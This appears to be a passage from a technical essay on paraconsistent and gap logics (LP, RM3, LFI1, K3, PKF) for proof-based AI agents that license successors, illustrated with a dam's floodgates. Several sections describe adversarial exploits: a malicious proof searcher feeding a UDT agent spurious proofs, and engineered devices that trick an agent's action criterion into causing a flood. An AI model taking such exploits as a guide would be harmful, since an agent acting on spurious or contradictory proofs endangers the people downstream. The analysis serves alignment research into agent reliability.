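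Even if nobody needs to make decisions about G*, and sentences about floodgates are not gluts, the parent would still have to establish this for every action open to the successor. LP gives it no way to do so. The natural way to deny that □φ is a glut is ¬(□φ ∧ ¬□φ), but this is a logical truth of LP, so the theory proves it for every φ, even when □φ is a glut.

Some logicians therefore add a symbol for consistency. In the *logics of formal inconsistency*, which Newton da Costa pioneered, ∘A means that A is consistent, and A, "not A" and ∘A together imply everything. A parent that could prove ∘□(b ⊃ G) could safely use release for that action, but it would need grounds for this other than checking the action itself. The symbol also brings a further problem, because if ∘A is true only when A is not a glut, and false only when it is, the designers can define a new conditional, "A is false and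 consistent, or B", that detaches.

### Detaching conditionals and Curry's argument

If the trouble comes from reading "if A, then B" as "not A, or B", a different conditional might fix it. In the discussion of *Paraconsistent Tiling Agents*, a commenter suggested LP⊃, which extends LP with an extra conditional. The draft's author thought that the conditional of RM3, another three-valued logic, would support the truth schema, and that LP⊃'s conditional therefore should too.

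In *On Consistency and Decidability in Some Paraconsistent Arithmetics*, Tedder (2021) defines the conditionals of RM3 and of a logic called A3, which appears to be LP⊃ under another name. In RM3, A → B is a glut if A and B are both gluts. Otherwise, it is just true if A is just false or B is just true, and just false in the remaining cases. In A3, A → B is just true if A is just false, and otherwise has the value of B. The consistency symbol defines this same conditional.

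Both conditionals validate modus ponens. In each logic, if A is designated and B is false only, then A → B is false only, so B is designated whenever A and A → B both are. Both conditionals also validate contraction, the inference from A → (A → B) to A → B, because neither truth table has a case where the premise is designated and the conclusion is not.

Together, these two properties allow Curry's paradox to prove that 0 = 1. For the Curry sentence C, "if C is true, then 0 = 1", the truth schema gives "if C, then if C, then 0 = 1". Contraction reduces this to "if C, then 0 = 1", which amounts to C, and detachment then gives 0 = 1. In the tables, the truth schema requires C to have a value that matches the value of "if C, then 0 = 1".

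| Value of C | C ⊃ 0 = 1 in LP | C → 0 = 1 in RM3 | C → 0 = 1 in A3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| true only | false only | false only | false only |
| both | **both** | false only | false only |
| false only | true only | true only | true only |

In LP, C can be a glut, but in the other two logics no value fits C. The draft's author had warned in the same reply that Curry's paradox makes any contracting conditional trivial, and that warning applies to both suggestions.

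Release for provability has the same problem as the truth schema. With either conditional in place of ⊃, all six lines of the shortened Löb argument are valid, so the theory proves every A. A detaching conditional therefore has to give up contraction, which is a different change to the logic from tolerating gluts.

### Arithmetic that runs out of consistent numbers

*Inconsistent models of arithmetic part I* (Priest, 1997) showed that a theory can contradict itself about particular calculations and still leave some statements unproved. It also classified all the finite structures that give rise to such theories.

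The construction starts from the ordinary numbers and merges some of them. In a simple case, the numbers below some m stay separate, while m and all later numbers become a single object. The numerals for m and m + 1 then name the same object, so "m = m + 1" is true. It is also false, because the object was formed from different numbers. Merging can give a sentence an additional truth value but never removes one, so every truth of ordinary arithmetic stays designated and some falsehoods become designated too.

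Let T be the set of all sentences designated in such a structure. Because the structure is finite, a computer can decide whether a sentence belongs to T, so a formula of ordinary arithmetic can express membership in T. Priest uses this formula as the provability predicate and proves release by cases. If T contains φ, it also contains ¬□φ ∨ φ. If T does not contain φ, then ¬□φ is a truth of ordinary arithmetic, so T contains ¬□φ and therefore the same disjunction. T also proves that it does not prove 0 = 1, since this too is a truth of ordinary arithmetic.

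T therefore has a computable list of axioms, proves release for every sentence, and correctly proves that it does not prove everything. No consistent classical theory with this much arithmetic can do either of the last two. But not proving everything is a weak guarantee, since T still proves m = m + 1. In a structure due to Paris and Sirokofskich, which Tedder describes, any two positive numbers are even both equal and unequal, and each is unequal to itself. Not every sentence is true in this structure, though, because 0 ≠ 0 is false and not also true. *On LP-Models of Arithmetic* (Paris and Sirokofskich, 2008) also refuted Priest's conjecture that all such structures essentially come from merging the numbers of a classical one.

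The proof by cases shows that release is weak in T. When T does not contain φ, release holds only because T contains ¬□φ. If the parent also obtains □φ, it has a contradiction but no support for φ.

This happens regularly with long sentences and long proofs. In the structure that merges everything from m upwards, all sentences with code numbers of at least m share one code. T proves some of these sentences and not others, so □φ is designated for those it proves and ¬□φ for the rest. Because the sentences share a code, both are designated for all of them. So T proves of every long sentence that it is provable and that it is not, including a long sentence according to which it is safe to open all the floodgates at once.

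Short sentences with only long proofs are in the same position. Suppose φ has a code below m, but every proof of φ has a code of at least m. Then T contains □φ, because it is an ordinary truth. T also contains "no number codes a proof of φ", because no number below m codes one and the merged object includes numbers that don't, which is enough for T to contain the claim that the merged object doesn't code one either. An agent that reasons in T can rely on □φ when φ is short and has a short proof, provided m also exceeds the other numbers used in checking it. Beyond that point, T contains both the claim that the successor has a proof and its negation.

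Priest observes that the least inconsistent number could be inordinately large, and that arithmetic restricted to smaller numbers is consistent. If the designers chose m to exceed the code of any proof a physical machine could write down, the parent would be relying only on proofs below a fixed bound, and classical arithmetic already proves release for those. For each φ, either some number below m codes a proof of φ, in which case the theory proves φ, or none does, in which case the theory proves that by checking each number below m. Either way, it proves "if φ has a proof with code below m, then φ". But a parent using this method has to go through every proof the successor might find, which is the work it wanted the successor to do.

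The contradictions also cannot be moved beyond all the ordinary numbers. Tedder describes infinite structures where only "non-standard" numbers, larger than every ordinary one, behave inconsistently. These structures do not fit a theory with release, because G* has an actual proof, whose code g is an ordinary number.

The failure of detachment also keeps the small numbers consistent. Peano arithmetic has the axiom that if two numbers have the same successor, they are the same number. In the merged structure, m and m + 1 are equal, and they are the successors of m − 1 and m. If the axiom's conditional allowed detachment, m − 1 = m would follow, then m − 2 = m − 1, and so on down to 0 = 1. With LP's conditional, this instance of the axiom is a glut, both true and false, and m − 1 = m does not follow. Tedder shows that structures with a consistent initial stretch and a finite loop violate the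 axiom when its conditional is that of RM3 or A3. Structures that consist entirely of a loop, like the hours on a clock, do satisfy it, but every number in them is unequal to itself.

A letter to the editors of Inference objects that Priest is not entitled to these results, because his own proof is invalid if he gives up modus ponens. He uses mathematical induction to show that merging preserves all truths, and the last step of an induction is modus ponens. Priest can answer that his reasoning *about* these structures concerns a consistent subject, where modus ponens is safe. A proof-based agent can't give this answer as easily, because when it asks whether its own theory is reliable, it has to reason inside that theory about provability statements that may be gluts.

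### Beall's case for doing without detachment

Most philosophers who accept gluts have spent decades looking for a conditional that satisfies modus ponens without leading to Curry's paradox. Beall thinks they can do without one. He accepts that modus ponens is invalid for the material conditional, and argues that people never relied on its validity.

Beall starts from the philosopher Gilbert Harman's distinction between logic and reasoning. Logic concerns what follows from what, while reasoning concerns which beliefs to adopt or drop. A person who notices that A and "if A, then B" lead to an absurd B may give up A instead of accepting B. On Beall's view, logic only rules out certain combinations of acceptance and rejection. If some premises imply that at least one of several alternatives holds, it is irrational to accept the premises while rejecting all the alternatives.

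In LP, A and A ⊃ B imply that either B holds or A is a glut, but logic does not settle which. People accept B because they reject contradictions, almost without noticing. There are rare exceptions to this principle, and Beall counts the liar sentence as one. He supports his account with a general result. If a conclusion follows from some premises in classical propositional logic, then LP implies that either the conclusion holds or some atomic sentence in the premises is a glut. Anyone prepared to reject all those gluts can therefore reason classically.

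This is a plausible account of how people who believe in gluts still do science. Beall presented it in an earlier talk, *Truth Without Detachment* (2012), to answer a challenge from the logician Solomon Feferman, who doubted that ordinary reasoning could be carried on in logics this weak. But the account relies on rejecting the glut, and that step happens outside the proof. A proof-based agent acts on what its theory proves, and in LP the parent can prove only "b ⊃ G, or □(b ⊃ G) is a glut". The parent's designers would have to add a rule for rejecting the second alternative.

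*Adaptive logics*, a programme started by the Belgian logician Diderik Batens, offer such a rule. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they let a reasoner apply classical inferences assuming the sentences involved are consistent, and withdraw the conclusions if a contradiction turns up later. This is sensible for a reasoner revising a theory, but an agent that has already opened the floodgates cannot undo that action when it withdraws the conclusion.

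The rule also fails in a case where the contradiction may never be found. For any sentence A, PA* proves □B and □B ⊃ A in five lines, where B is the sentence □B ⊃ A. So it proves "A, or □B is a glut", and an agent that rejects gluts by default will accept A. If A is 0 = 1, a human reasoner would see that □B is more likely to be a glut, and might then distrust the same argument for every other A. If A is "opening every gate keeps the water below the wall", an agent applying the rule mechanically gets no such warning. It can't count on finding a proof of ¬□B either, because the obvious way to derive it, from "¬□B, or A" and the falsity of A, is invalid in LP. The designers could forbid the default for provability statements, but then the parent could not get from □(b ⊃ G) to b ⊃ G, and so could not license the successor.

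## When a theory proves both safety and disaster

LP, the three-valued logic of the last section, proves too little to license a successor. A theory that contradicts itself may also prove conflicting claims about the agent's own actions. The action criterion requires only that T prove "if a, then G". If T also proves "if a, then not G", the criterion still permits a, even though the agent has proved that a will fail.

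### Vacuous proofs and contradictory ones

In classical logic, "if a, then G" and "if a, then not G" are consistent with each other, and together they are equivalent to "not a". Suppose gate 3 at the dam is welded shut and T's axioms include this. T then proves that if someone opens gate 3, the water stays below the wall, and also that if someone opens it, the water goes over. Both theorems are true because nobody will open gate 3. Such proofs are *vacuous*, and here they do no harm.

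Vacuous proofs about an action can mislead an agent when the agent's own decision rules that action out. The online post *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* concerns programs that follow updateless decision theory (UDT) and choose by looking for proofs about their own choices. The program in the post receives a proof from outside, checks it, and takes whichever action the proof shows to be best. Suppose it can take $5 or $10, and a malicious proof searcher gives it a valid proof of "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get nothing". The program takes the $5, so it doesn't take the $10, and the second conditional is vacuously true.

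Löb's theorem explains how such a proof can exist. If T proves the pair of conditionals, the searcher finds the proof, the program takes the $5, and the pair is true. T can formalize this reasoning, so it proves release for the pair, meaning that if T proves the pair, the pair is true. By Löb's theorem, T then proves the pair itself. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (Casper, 2020) describes the same problem for an agent that obeys any proof about what it will do. The known remedy is an agent that would act against such a proof.

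The two conditionals lead to a contradiction once T also proves a. This can easily happen, because the agent's program is a computation, and T can usually prove step by step what it did. So if T has proved "not a" and the agent takes a anyway because of a vacuous proof, T ends up proving both "a" and "not a".

The Troll Bridge puzzle depends on this step. A troll will blow up a bridge if the agent crosses it for a bad reason, such as a flaw in its logic. In the version Casper presents, the agent supposes it can prove that crossing destroys the bridge. If it crossed anyway, its logic would be inconsistent, so the troll would blow up the bridge. The agent has now shown that if it can prove crossing destroys the bridge, then crossing does destroy it. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove that crossing destroys the bridge without assuming it first. It refuses to cross even if the possible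 loss is tiny and it had thought an explosion very unlikely.

### How far a contradiction spreads

If a classical theory contains any contradiction, it licenses every action. A contradiction in an LP theory need not have this effect. PA*, the LP arithmetic from the draft on tiling agents, proves both G* and its negation, where G* is the sentence stating that G* is unprovable. No rule of LP leads from that contradiction to a claim about floodgates.

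But some contradictions do license actions, because in LP "if a, then G" follows from "not a" alone and from G alone. Suppose the designers gave T two flood forecasts as axioms, one implying that the water will stay below the wall all year and the other implying that it won't. T then proves both G and "not G". From G it proves "if a, then G" for every action a, including opening all the gates at once. Similarly, if T proves a contradiction about one of the agent's own actions a, it proves "not a", which licenses a for any goal. So LP protects the agent from contradictions about unrelated matters, but not from contradictions about its goal or its choices.

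*Relevant logics* reject these two inferences because their conditional requires a connection between its parts, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. But such a conditional typically allows detachment, so a theory with release can't also allow contraction for it.

### A device that works only without a proof

Contradictions about provability can also lead, through the agent's surroundings, to contradictions about whether its goal is achieved. Suppose an engineer offers the agent a device for running the gates. Once switched on, the device keeps the water below the wall while searching through all the proofs in T, one by one. If it ever finds a proof that using the device achieves the agent's goal, it opens every gate and the water goes over the wall.

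Let u be "the agent uses the device", and let S be the sentence "if u, then G" that the criterion requires. While the device is on, the water stays below the wall exactly when T does not prove S. To keep the logic simple, let G be the sentence ¬□S, "no number codes a proof of S". S is then the sentence ¬u ∨ ¬□S. A theory with release for S allows the following argument.

1. ¬□S ∨ S, by release.
2. ¬□S ∨ (¬u ∨ ¬□S), which is line 1 with S written out.
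3. ¬u ∨ ¬□S, by contraction. This is S, "if u, then G".
4. □S, from 3 by necessitation.
5. ¬u ∨ □S, from 4. This is "if u, then not G".

All five lines are valid in LP. (If the axioms give only a material equivalence between G and ¬□S, line 3 needs chaining, which LP lacks.) Line 3 satisfies the criterion, so the agent may switch on the device. If it does, the device finds the same proof and opens the gates.

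In classical logic, lines 3 and 4 also yield "not u", which would make the double proof vacuous, but LP does not allow this step. In LP, the theory can include the statement that the agent uses the device, provided that □S is a glut. G is then a glut too, so it counts as true in the theory while the valley is under water. The device did find a proof, and no further fact about numbers makes "it found none" true in a way that would help the people downstream.

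A commenter on the draft asked whether a proof in PA* guarantees truth for some class of sentences, such as the Π1 sentences, and expected that it would not for these. The commenter was right, because G* is a Π1 sentence that PA* proves, and the code of that proof is a counterexample to G*.

An agent whose theory T is classical and sound, and which switches on the device as soon as it has a proof of S, never switches it on. If T proved S, the agent would use the device and the device would fail, so S would be false. A sound theory doesn't prove falsehoods, so T does not prove S. Because T does not prove S, the device works. If the engineer switched it on by hand, it would search forever and the water would stay below the wall.

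If T also describes the agent's rule, it even proves "if u, then not G", because the agent uses the device only if T proves S, and the device fails if T proves S. This theorem is vacuously true because the agent never uses the device. T cannot prove that the agent will leave the device off, because T would then prove S vacuously and the agent would use the device.

| Agent's theory | Does it prove S? | What the agent does | Result |
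|---|---|---|---|
| Classical and sound | no | leaves the device off | forgoes a device that would have worked |
| LP with release | yes, and also "if u, then not G" | may switch it on | flood if it does |
| Classical and inconsistent | yes, and everything else | may do anything | nothing ruled out |

No rule could do well with a device set to fail exactly when that rule permits its use, so release is not to blame for the agent's failure to benefit. Casper argues more generally that for any agent, however it reasons, there are situations in which it cannot carry out the best policy. But release does change the kind of failure, because the agent may now cause the flood that its rule was meant to prevent, whereas the sound agent only misses an opportunity.

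### The guarded condition

In the discussion of the draft, a commenter suggested a stricter criterion. The agent would take a only if T proves

(a → G) ∧ ¬(a → ¬G).

The commenter doubted that this would solve the problem, because they suspected that "consistently" is hard to express in a paraconsistent logic. IAFF User 4, who wrote the draft, was more hopeful and eventually decided to require the guard, because an agent without it would take actions that it can prove will not achieve G.

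With LP's conditional, a → ¬G means "not a, or not G", so its negation is "a and G". Since "a and G" implies a → G, the guarded condition requires only a proof of "a and G", so the agent must prove that it will take the action before it may take it.

In a classical theory this is less absurd than it sounds. Suppose the agent has one action to consider, is certain to take it if T proves "a and G", and has a proof of a → G. T then proves that if "a and G" is provable, the agent takes a, and so both a and G hold. This is release for "a and G", so by Löb's theorem T proves "a and G". The agent thus proves that it will act, and acts. But the proof of Löb's theorem breaks down in PA*, which is why the draft adopted LP. PA* therefore needs the guard but lacks the usual way to satisfy it.

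The table compares the original criterion with the guarded one for each combination of values in LP. "Yes" marks a designated value.

| a | G | Original: a → G | Guarded: a ∧ G | Disaster: a → ¬G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true only | true only | yes | yes | no |
| true only | **both** | yes | **yes** | **yes** |
| true only | false only | no | no | yes |
| both | true only | yes | yes | yes |
| both | both | yes | yes | yes |
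| both | false only | yes | no | yes |
| false only | any | yes | no | yes |

The guard removes the vacuous cases in the last row and the case where a is a glut and G is false only. It does not remove the case where the agent takes the action and G is a glut, as happened with the device.

IAFF User 4 argued that the guard only requires "a implies G" to be true and not also false, and that LP has a truth value for this. But LP cannot express that a sentence has that value. Changing part of an LP sentence from "true only" to "both" can add a truth value to the whole but never removes one, so any LP formula that is assertible when A is true only is still assertible when A is both true and false. In the same reply, User 4 also argued that release lets the parent prove any guarded condition the successor can prove. But the parent has to detach to get from "the successor has proved it" to the condition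 itself, and LP doesn't allow that. Contradictions in PA* are rare, but that doesn't help, because the device makes the water level depend on one of them.

The engineer can also adapt the device to the guard. Let C be the guarded condition, "u and G", and suppose the device opens the gates if it finds a proof of C. G is now ¬□C, and release for C is ¬□C ∨ (u ∧ ¬□C). Both alternatives imply ¬□C, so T proves G. If T can also prove u, perhaps from a fixed operating schedule, it proves C. Necessitation then gives □C, or "not G". The agent has satisfied the guard, so it switches on the device, which finds the proof and opens the gates. If T can't prove u, the guard never allows the agent to use the device.

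### Adding an operator for consistency

Da Costa's logics of formal inconsistency add a symbol that LP lacks, ∘, which means "is consistent". Walter Carnielli and Marcelo Coniglio later gave a comprehensive account of these logics.

LFI1, a three-valued logic that contains LP as a proper part, is a suitable example. *The Dynamic Turn in Paraconsistency* (2026) shows how to define a *strong negation* in LFI1 with ∘. The formula is ¬A ∧ ∘A, and it holds only when A is false and not also true. Similarly, A ∧ ∘A holds only when A is true and not also false. The designers can now write the guard that IAFF User 4 had in mind, "u and G, and G is consistent".

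The engineer replies with a device that searches for a proof of this new condition, C′. Since G is now ¬□C′, and a sentence is consistent in LFI1 exactly when its negation is, C′ is the sentence u ∧ ¬□C′ ∧ ∘□C′. Release again gives ¬□C′. If T also proves u and ∘□C′, then it proves C′ and, by necessitation, □C′. But □C′, ¬□C′ and ∘□C′ together imply everything, so T licenses every action. If T cannot prove ∘□C′, the agent leaves the device off, as the sound classical agent did. The operator gives the agent a safe way to abstain, but only if the designers are careful about which sentences T can prove consistent. They can't declare all provability statements consistent, because then the contradiction about G* would imply everything.

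A weaker operator would make the agent too cautious. *Possibilistic Logic over a Logic of Formal Inconsistency* (2026) discusses a logic in which a sentence can be inconsistent without being contradictory. An agent that required ∘G in such a logic might refuse an action even though its theory contains no contradiction about G.

Philosophers call this pattern *revenge*. The vocabulary a theory introduces to deal with one paradox can be used to state another. Berto's *Absolute Contradiction, Dialetheism, and Revenge* gives a general version for theories with an unrestricted truth predicate. Let J be an operator for "it is just true that", so that JA and ¬A together imply everything, and let L be the sentence "it is just true that L is not true". If L holds, then "L is not true" is just true, yet L is true as well, and everything follows. If L is only false, then "L is not true" is just true,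 which is L itself, so L holds after all and no value fits it.

Berto finds a similar problem with a device that philosophers sometimes use instead of an operator. To rule out A, they assert "if A, then everything is true", using a conditional that detaches. This can't rule out the Curry sentence K, "if K is true, then everything is true", because the assertion that rules out K is K itself. A weaker formula does rule out K, but it creates a new Curry sentence that requires a still weaker formula, and so on without end. The device is also too strong for ordinary falsehoods. Someone who denies that Hartford is in Rhode Island doesn't mean that everything would be true if it were.

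Beall adds separate rules for particular subjects instead of using an operator. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he proposes adding the rule "from A and ¬A, infer everything" to a theory for each sentence A that its users take to be consistent. This suits people who check their theories, because they respond to an absurd result by looking for the mistake. For an agent that acts on whatever it proves, the same result would license every action. Its designers would have to make it stop as soon as it proved 0 = 1, and it might act on some other consequence first.

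### Searching for a proof of disaster

The designers could keep the logic unchanged and check T from outside. The agent would take a if T proves "if a, then G" and does *not* prove "if a, then not G". This rule handles the original device correctly, since line 5 is a proof of disaster. But the agent can't establish by searching that no such proof exists, because however many proofs it has checked, the next one might be a proof of disaster.

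The agent might try to prove in T that T does not prove disaster, but it can't if T is classical and consistent. An inconsistent classical theory proves everything, so a proof that T fails to prove some sentence is also a proof that T is consistent, which Gödel's second theorem rules out. A theory with release can prove such claims, but G* shows that they are unreliable.

Priest's finite structures of arithmetic partly solve this problem. Their theories are decidable, so an agent can confirm that a proof of disaster is absent. But to license a successor, the parent has to reason *in* T about the result of the successor's check, and for every long sentence, T proves both that it is provable and that it is not.

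It is more practical for the agent to look for a proof of disaster only up to some length and act if it finds none. One natural bound is the length of the proof of safety, as in the modified arithmetic in which a proof doesn't count if the negation has a proof that is as short or shorter. The device defeats this rule if proofs in T must write out each check in full. Getting from line 3 to line 4 then requires verifying the proof of safety symbol by symbol, so the proof of disaster is longer than the proof of safety and the search misses it. A larger bound would catch this device but might miss others. No computable bound is enough for every sentence unless T is decidable, because a computer could decide what T proves by searching up to that bound.

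The search is easier when the contradictions come from T's data. In *How a Computer Should Think*, the logician Nuel Belnap argued that a computer that receives information from several sources should sometimes use a logic with four values. The values record whether the computer has been told that a basic statement is true, told that it is false, told both, or told neither. "Both" describes the computer's records, not the river. If one gauge reports that the water has passed a mark and another reports that it has not, the agent can find both reports in its log and refuse to act until somebody has inspected the gauges. Because the log is finite, the agent can also confirm that it contains no denial of a given statement.

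This works for the reports themselves but not for everything that follows from them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that methods for removing contradictions from a database can't guarantee success, because no general algorithm recognises logical falsehood. So for a derived statement, "told only true" means that no proof of the opposite has been found so far.

Agents that pool their results run into a related problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Truth Values* describes a server that receives reports from other computers. One reports that a sentence is true only, and another that it is both true and false. The server needs sixteen values instead of four, because it has to record which combination of the four it has received. A parent that relies on two successors could receive the same two reports about whether an action is safe. If the values record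 proofs, the parent should believe the successor that reports "both", because that successor has found a proof of disaster and the other has not found one yet.

### Rejection and dilemmas

Priest thinks that people who accept some contradictions can still rule things out, by *rejecting* them. To reject A is to refuse to believe it, which on his view differs from accepting "not A". Someone who thinks A is a glut accepts both A and "not A", so does not reject A. But nobody can coherently accept and reject the same sentence. Priest grants that no choice of words can rule something out in this way. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he writes that a speaker can't "ensure that the words she utters behave consistently".

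A machine could implement rejection by keeping a list of sentences that it refuses to act on. It ought to put "if u, then G" on the list when it faces the device. But T proves both that sentence and "if u, then not G", and gives no reason to reject the first rather than the second. Asked how to tell acceptable contradictions from unacceptable ones, Priest answers that each case has to be judged on its merits. A person can do that by thinking about how the device works, but a proof-based agent can use only its theory and its rule.

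Rejection would not help the parent either, as Berto explains. Rejecting is an act a person performs on a whole sentence, so it can't form part of a longer one. The parent needs to reason "if the successor has not rejected b → G, then b is safe", which puts rejection inside a conditional. The designers could replace the act with a predicate, "is on the successor's list", so that the parent could reason about the list, but the language could then also contain sentences about whether they themselves are on it.

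In *A Paradox of Rejection*, Brouwer argues that even ideal agents can't avoid some cognitive failing. Let R be the sentence "I reject R". Suppose an agent is always right about its own attitudes and has an opinion about each of them. If it accepts R, it accepts that it rejects R, so it does reject R. If it rejects R, it knows this, so it accepts R. If it does neither, it knows that it does not reject R, so it rejects the claim that it does, and that claim is R. In each case it both accepts and rejects R. Treating R as a glut doesn't help, because rejection is useful only if it excludes acceptance. A machine could escape by having no opinion about parts of its own list, but then its parent could not rely on the list to be complete.

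Berto's own proposal starts from exclusion in the world, such as the way being in one place keeps an object from being somewhere else at the same time. He treats exclusion as a basic notion that logic does not define. He hopes it avoids revenge, but he hasn't yet proved that a formal theory containing it would not imply everything. Exclusion fits the floodgates well, since a gate can't be both fully open and fully shut. It also fits a single run of a proof checker, which prints one verdict or the other. But it doesn't give the parent a verdict on proofs nobody has found yet.

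The remaining response is to accept that the agent faces a dilemma. Brouwer reports an example from Priest, the sentence p, "it is irrational to believe p". Anyone who believed p would believe something they considered irrational to believe, so one ought not to believe p. But then p is true, so one ought to believe it. Priest accepts both conclusions. By analogy, T proves both that the device achieves the goal and that it fails, so the agent both ought to use it and ought not to.

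This may be the right description of the agent's situation, but the switch still has to be either on or off. The action criterion never requires the agent to act, so its designers could add a rule that the agent leaves the switch off whenever T proves both safety and disaster. To follow that rule, the agent has to find the proof of disaster before it acts on the proof of safety. And if T also proves that doing nothing will flood the valley, leaving the switch off is no longer a safe default.

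## Statements with no truth value

A theory that tolerates contradictions can permit an action that it also proves disastrous. Another approach is to treat paradoxical sentences as *gaps*, which are neither true nor false. If the liar sentence is a gap, the theory proves neither it nor its negation, so no contradiction arises. But the parent then loses a form of reasoning that it needs to approve a successor.

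### Strong Kleene logic

The usual logic for gaps is strong Kleene logic (K3), named after the mathematician Stephen Kleene. It has the same truth tables as LP, with "neither" in place of "both", and "if A, then B" is again short for "not A, or B".

| A ⊃ B | B true | B neither | B false |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A true** | true | neither | false |
| **A neither** | true | neither | neither |
| **A false** | true | true | true |

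The difference is that LP designates the middle value and K3 does not, so in K3 only true sentences are fit to assert. This makes detachment valid, because B must be true if A and A ⊃ B are. Chaining and contraction are also valid. But "if A, then A" can fail, since it amounts to "not A, or A", which has no truth value when A has none.

Saul Kripke's theory of truth introduces sentences with no truth value into arithmetic. Kripke starts with the word "true" uninterpreted and gives arithmetical sentences their ordinary values. At each later stage, "φ is true" receives whatever value φ already has, until a further stage would change nothing. At such a *fixed point*, φ and "φ is true" always have the same status, and the liar sentence has no value. Caie (2011) points out in *Paradox and Belief* that, oddly, we may infer the liar sentence from "the liar sentence is true", but we can't assert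 "if the liar sentence is true, then it is true".

### Why the parent cannot discharge its assumption

Conditional proof, the rule that would discharge the parent's supposition, fails in K3. A always follows from A, but "if A, then A" is not true when A has no truth value. The rule is safe only if the theory also proves "A or not A", which rules out that case.

Halbach and Horsten (2006), in *Axiomatizing Kripke's Theory of Truth*, developed a formal theory of Kripke's truth predicate called PKF, for "partial Kripke–Feferman". PKF proves φ exactly when it proves "φ is true", and it can also pass between the two under a supposition. (Its logic is slightly stricter than K3, because a valid inference must also carry falsity backwards, from the conclusion to some premise. Detachment therefore works for theorems but not under every supposition.)

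A parent that has established "'b → G' is true" can infer b → G and act on it. But to license a successor, the parent has to reason about proofs it hasn't seen, so it needs the conditional "if 'b → G' is true, then b → G" for every action b. It can suppose that "b → G" is true and derive b → G, but it can't discharge the supposition without showing that "b → G" has a truth value.

The successor acts on proofs rather than truth, so it also matters whether provability statements can be gaps. Suppose the successor takes b exactly when it finds a proof of b → G. If □(b → G) is a gap, then so is b. The description of the successor's design, "if it takes b, then it has a proof", then has a gap on both sides and is itself a gap, so the parent can't even assert how its successor works.

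If a K3 theory adds release as an axiom, □φ ⊃ φ for every φ, it proves everything, because K3 validates every line of the shortened Löb argument from the discussion of PA*, including the final detachment that LP blocks. Release could still hold under a supposition, but only if some provability statements have no truth value. Otherwise the parent could discharge the supposition and derive □φ ⊃ φ.

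Field added a second conditional to K3. As Caie explains, this conditional allows detachment and makes φ equivalent to "φ is true" for every φ. By Curry's argument, it can't also allow contraction, so it moves the difficulty to another step.

### One gap blocks a claim about every action

In K3, "everything has property P" is true only if every instance is true. If one instance has no truth value and the rest are true, the universal claim has no truth value either.

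Suppose the machine at the dam also runs a public notice board, and its goal G is that the water stays below the wall and every notice on the board is true. The successor can choose from a thousand notices. The first 999 report water levels, and the parent can show that displaying any of them is compatible with G. Notice 1000 reads "Notice 1000 is not true". If the successor displays it, G can't be true, and if the water also stays below the wall, G is neither true nor false. The parent therefore can't prove "whatever the successor displays, G" unless it can show that the successor won't display notice 1000.

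The parent can exclude notice 1000 by proving the claim only for notices that do not contain the word "true". A computer can check that notice 1000 contains that word, so the notice does not affect the restricted claim. Restricting the claim to notices that are either true or false does not work, because "notice 1000 is either true or false" also has no truth value.

LP makes the opposite error. Suppose the agent takes action a and G has the middle value.

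| Logic | Is "if a, then G" assertible? | Is "if a, then not G" assertible? | Action criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| LP (gluts) | yes | yes | permits a |
| K3 (gaps) | no | no | does not permit a |

An agent whose logic allows gaps therefore errs by doing too little. If "the device's search finds a proof" were a gap, the agent could not prove that the device from the last section works, and would leave it off. Halbach and Horsten prove that every theorem of PKF is true in every one of Kripke's fixed points. So if the axioms about the river are also true, PKF meets the outer requirement that whatever the agent proves about its actions is true.

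### Goals about water and goals about truth

Most goals for a dam do not mention truth. If G is only "the water never rises above the wall", and the machine describes its actions in arithmetic, PKF treats both the goal and the descriptions classically. Halbach and Horsten show that PKF contains ordinary Peano arithmetic and proves "'φ' is true if and only if φ" for every arithmetical φ. In this case the parent has the conditional that it could have lost to gaps, but it still lacks the step from "PKF proves φ" to "φ is true". By the earlier six-premise argument, Löb's theorem rules out that step for any theory that keeps arithmetic classical.

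Gaps are more useful when the goal itself mentions truth. The logician Solomon Feferman's theory KF, which is older than PKF, describes Kripke's truth predicate from outside, in classical logic, and counts gaps as not true. In the version that Halbach and Horsten discuss, KF proves "if φ is true, then φ" for every sentence φ. It also proves both the liar sentence and that the liar sentence is not true. A machine that displayed every theorem of KF would therefore eventually display a sentence that KF proves is not true. This would not happen with a machine that displayed theorems of PKF, because PKF proves each of its theorems to be true.

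The PKF parent still can't prove this about a successor in general. If PKF could prove that all its theorems are true, it could also prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem rules out. So the parent could check each notice as the successor proposed it, but could not approve the successor's whole policy in advance.

Nicolai and Stern (2021) warn in *Modes of Truth* that notions such as truth, belief and knowledge can produce new paradoxes when they interact. A theory that handles each notion separately may therefore still fail when a goal combines truth with belief or knowledge.

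### How much weaker the partial theory is

A parent can verify a successor with a weaker theory by defining truth for the successor's language and showing, by induction on the length of proofs, that everything the successor proves is true. A parent that reasons in PKF can do this for a successor that reasons in Peano arithmetic. It can then define a second truth predicate, for sentences that contain the first, and verify a somewhat stronger successor, and so on.

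Logicians use *ordinals*, which continue counting past the finite numbers, to measure how far this process can go. The first ordinal after all the finite numbers is ω. Later ones include ω², ω³ and eventually ω^ω, which is larger than every finite power of ω. The ordinal ε₀ is much larger still, and is the first one beyond ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on. Halbach and Horsten show that PKF proves the same arithmetical sentences as a hierarchy of truth predicates for all levels below ω^ω. KF proves the same arithmetical sentences as the longer hierarchy for all levels below ε₀.

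PKF falls short because, like the parent, it can't in general turn an inference into a conditional. To climb the hierarchy, a theory needs induction along longer and longer orderings. In PKF, Halbach and Horsten can infer "φ holds of everything below β + ω^k" from "φ holds of everything below β", for one fixed number k at a time. Gerhard Gentzen's classical proof turns such an inference into a conditional and applies induction to that conditional. PKF can't do this for sentences that may be gaps.

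There is some dispute about whether PKF's weakness comes from its logic or its particular axioms. *Iterated reflection principles over full disquotational truth* (2017) gives a reason to think it comes from the logic. For sentences about truth, PKF proves induction only along orderings shorter than ω^ω, and the underlying arithmetic already proves that much without any axioms about truth.

The lost strength is recoverable in several ways:

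- *KF, PKF, and Reinhardt's Program* (2020) studies versions of PKF that simply add induction along every ordering shorter than ε₀.
- Field showed that PKF matches KF if it has an extra predicate for sentences that behave classically.
- *Nonclassical truth with classical strength* (2020), which reports Field's result, recovers the strength by adding a conditional from a logic called HYPE, with which it can imitate Gentzen's proof.

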